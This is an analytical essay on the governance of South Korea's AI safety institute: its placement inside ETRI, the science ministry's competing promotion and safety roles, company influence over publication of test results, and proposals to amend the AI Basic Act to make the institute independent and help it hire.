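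The institute is most likely a division of ETRI, which would make ETRI the legal employer of its staff. ETRI lists the institute among its own laboratories and divisions, and The Asia Business Daily reported that the October 2024 plan put the new organisation inside ETRI. *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper on what "AI safety" means, also lists ETRI e-mail addresses for two of the institute's researchers. None of these sources is a founding charter.

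Article 12 of the AI Basic Act puts the institute under the ministry, according to *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, develop standards and technology for evaluating safety, and cooperate with other countries. In the Stimson Center's analysis of the Act, Lee writes that the minister is to "establish, designate, or operate" the institute and two other bodies. "Operate" probably applies to the institute, because the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to designating a policy centre but to the "operation" of the safety institute.

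If that reading is right, the institute legally belongs to the minister, who has chosen to run it at ETRI. The ministry could then probably move it elsewhere without amending Article 12, but it would still belong to the minister.

### What ETRI controls

ETRI supplied the institute's first eight people and still handles its job applications. Lee Jeong-heon is asking for the institute to have its own budget and power over personnel, which implies that it has neither now.

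ETRI also had a part in choosing the director. Its president, Bang Seung-chan, was already discussing candidates in June 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. He named Ha Jung-woo, who then led AI research at Naver Cloud. The ministry appointed Kim, an academic, in November. Kim was probably the better choice for independence, since a Korean safety institute would want to test Naver's models.

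When it opened, Asia Business Daily wrote that the institute's affiliation with ETRI had brought some limitations, but the only one the newspaper described was a shortage of staff. In September 2026, Lee Jeong-heon said the structure also limits independent evaluation. 김 does not report him giving an example of ETRI influencing a test.

Being part of ETRI may still give the institute a conflict of interest, though Lee Jeong-heon doesn't raise it. ETRI develops AI and markets its technology, earning 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years. Some of the companies that pay those royalties may well make products the institute tests. The conflict seems fairly mild, because ETRI doesn't compete with frontier model developers and is unlikely to depend much on any single licence.

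The government has said little about why it chose ETRI. In the remarks that Daum summarises, Lee Jong-ho, then science minister, said Korea needed a safety institute because people were anxious about the risks of AI and somebody had to work out which applications were good and which were bad. He gave no reason for putting it at ETRI.

The reasons were probably practical. The government was in a hurry, and ETRI already had AI researchers, a payroll and the legal standing to sign contracts. Setting up a new body with its own statute would have taken much longer. Bang also saw an advantage in the job's status, because he expected even the best candidates to want to run the country's only AI safety institute.

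### The ministry's two jobs

The ministry has more control over the institute than ETRI does, because the ministry's control rests on the Act and a presidential decree. The ministry drafted the decree, which covers how the institute operates, and the president signed it on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect (Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026)). The government can change a decree without a vote in the Assembly, so it could increase or reduce the institute's freedom fairly quickly.

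The Act gives the ministry two aims that can conflict. Article 1 refers to protecting human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). When it announced the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had focused on promotion rather than regulation. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called the decree a cornerstone of Korea's position as one of the world's top three AI powers.

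When the Act passed, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed the institute as part of a "promotion system". This is weaker evidence against the institute's independence than the English suggests, because the Korean term in the Act, 추진체계, means the arrangements for carrying out a policy and has no particular connection with promoting an industry.

The conflict is clearest in the national foundation model project, a competition whose entries the institute has tested. The ministry wants the winning models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that Motif Technologies is no longer in the competition and the other three second-round teams remain. The article doesn't discuss the safety institute, so what follows is an inference from the ministry's two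 roles.

The ministry chose the teams, and its reputation is tied to their success. A finding that one of their models readily helps with cyberattacks would embarrass the ministry as well as the company. Officials could avoid this without altering a result, by delaying publication or asking for a comparison with older and weaker models. The Kanana report did compare Kanana with older models, although Kanana was not part of the competition by then and there may have been an innocent reason.

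In August Bae said publicly that the project's evaluation system was behind global standards, which is some evidence against the suspicion. A minister who says that about his own project might also accept an unfavourable safety report, though it is easier to criticise a test than the models.

The conflict could get worse. Nam reports that the ministry is considering a special purpose company to develop a frontier model but had made no decision by the end of September. If the government invested in such a company, the institute would be testing a product in which the government had a direct financial interest.

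Britain and the United States also keep their institutes inside government. Britain's is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the British AI industry. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The British institute is closer to its minister than the Korean one, which has ETRI in between. Britain's record suggests that a safety institute can do serious work from inside a ministry. But the British and American institutes mostly test models that private companies built for their own purposes. Korea's needs more protection from its ministry than they do because it has to test models that the ministry picked and paid for.

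### The institute and the companies

The 24-member consortium fits Kim's description of the institute as a partner to companies, not a regulator. According to Asia Business Daily, he said at the opening that each company and university had presented what it could contribute, and that the members would share solutions to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles.

There is a good case for working this way, because a company will more readily show its weaknesses to a body that can't fine it. Kakao, a member of the consortium, let the institute test Kanana, for example. Through the consortium, the institute can also hear about problems before they reach the press.

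Kim's promise of June 2026 lets companies block publication, which is harder to defend. Suppose the institute tests ten models, three do badly, and their developers refuse to have the results published. The public then sees seven reports, all favorable, and concludes that the models are safer than they are. The institute already publishes a list of the models it has tested, and could reduce this problem without a quarrel by marking the ones whose developers refused publication.

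ITIF wants the Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate AI systems already in use in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish what it finds. This would replace the Act's computing threshold, which ITIF considers a poor guide to risk. The institute already tests released models, so the main gain would be a clear mandate to publish and to examine systems in use in places such as hospitals, where an outsider can't just buy an account. ITIF doesn't propose taking the institute away from the ministry.

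The ministry's involvement may even be useful, because Article 40 lets the ministry demand data from companies and inspect them when it suspects a violation. The institute has no such power of its own. A fully separate institute might find it harder to get the ministry to use that power on its behalf, and it would certainly need some rule for obtaining the information.

### The proposal to make it independent

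Lee Jeong-heon wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute legal independence, its own budget and the power to hire and manage its own staff. He presents this as part of a national defence against AI threats that are already visible.

He does not appear to have filed a bill. Seven weeks before his call, 안 (2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* that lawmakers had filed nine other bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Seven had gone to the science committee, of which Lee Jeong-heon is a member, and two were still at the public notice stage. None of the eight bills that 안 describes would change the institute's status.

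However, a bill proposed by Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party would make the institute's independence a more urgent question. It would have the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. If a test result could help put a company's model under state management, the company would have a much stronger reason to attack the tester's independence, and the ministry would have a stronger reason to care about the result.

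The Assembly could add provisions on the institute without much difficulty. It amended the Act twice before the Act took effect, according to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's contents page (2026). In the current version, the chapter on technology and industry has two articles on AI research institutions that do not appear in ITIF's 2025 summary.

Government policy also favours amendment over new legislation. On 6 November the presidential council on AI strategy, chaired by Ha, adopted a framework under which ministries should first consider amending the AI Basic Act or other existing laws. The framework also calls for filling gaps in the law on defence and security, which is consistent with Lee Jeong-heon's argument. But he would face much competition for the Assembly's time. Its members have introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous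 Assembly's full four years (박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

Digital Today reports that the ministry set up a research group of more than 40 experts on improving the Act, with subcommittees for academics and lawyers, industry, and civil society. The group could take up the institute's status, though the ministry would then be deciding how much of its own control to give up. The ministry doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Lee Jeong-heon on this point, and Kim's comments in the same article by 김 were about evaluation, not legal status.

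### Whether independence would help it hire

Lee Jeong-heon also says ETRI's structure makes it hard to hire specialists. The ministry recently tried to hire AI specialists directly, with poor results.

In July 2026 the ministry set up a unit to build public AI services, led by a former vice president of Kakao, and advertised 26 fixed-term civil service posts for specialists. Eleven people passed the selection but four withdrew, and iNews24 reported in November that the ministry expected to fill only seven posts. Pay is the likely reason. The normal ceiling for 23 of the 26 posts was below 100 million won a year, while AI developers with more than twelve years' experience earned an average of about 107 million won in early 2025, and some at large companies made 200 million with bonuses.

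Moving the institute's staff from ETRI into the ministry would therefore probably make hiring harder. Lee Jeong-heon instead proposes an institute with its own personnel powers, which might not have to follow civil-service pay scales. But those powers would help only if the institute also had permission to pay more and the money to do it. The British institute reportedly pays up to 200 million won even though it is part of a government department, which suggests that pay rules matter more than legal independence.

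ETRI may have an advantage in hiring. In June 2024 the government let state research institutes spend their technology royalties on staff, which in effect removed the cap on researchers' salaries. Bang said this opened a way to attract the best scholars. According to Asia Business Daily, ETRI gained more from the change than any other institute.

ETRI's royalties averaged about 34 billion won a year, nearly four times the safety institute's 2026 budget. Five per cent of the royalties would be 1.7 billion won, enough to pay 17 people an extra 100 million won each, while the institute has only six technical evaluators. However, Bang was talking about the director's job and did not promise the money to anyone else. ETRI's other laboratories earn most of the royalties and would presumably object to sharing them. A separate institute would have no claim to ETRI's royalties and would be unlikely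 to earn many patents by testing other people's models.
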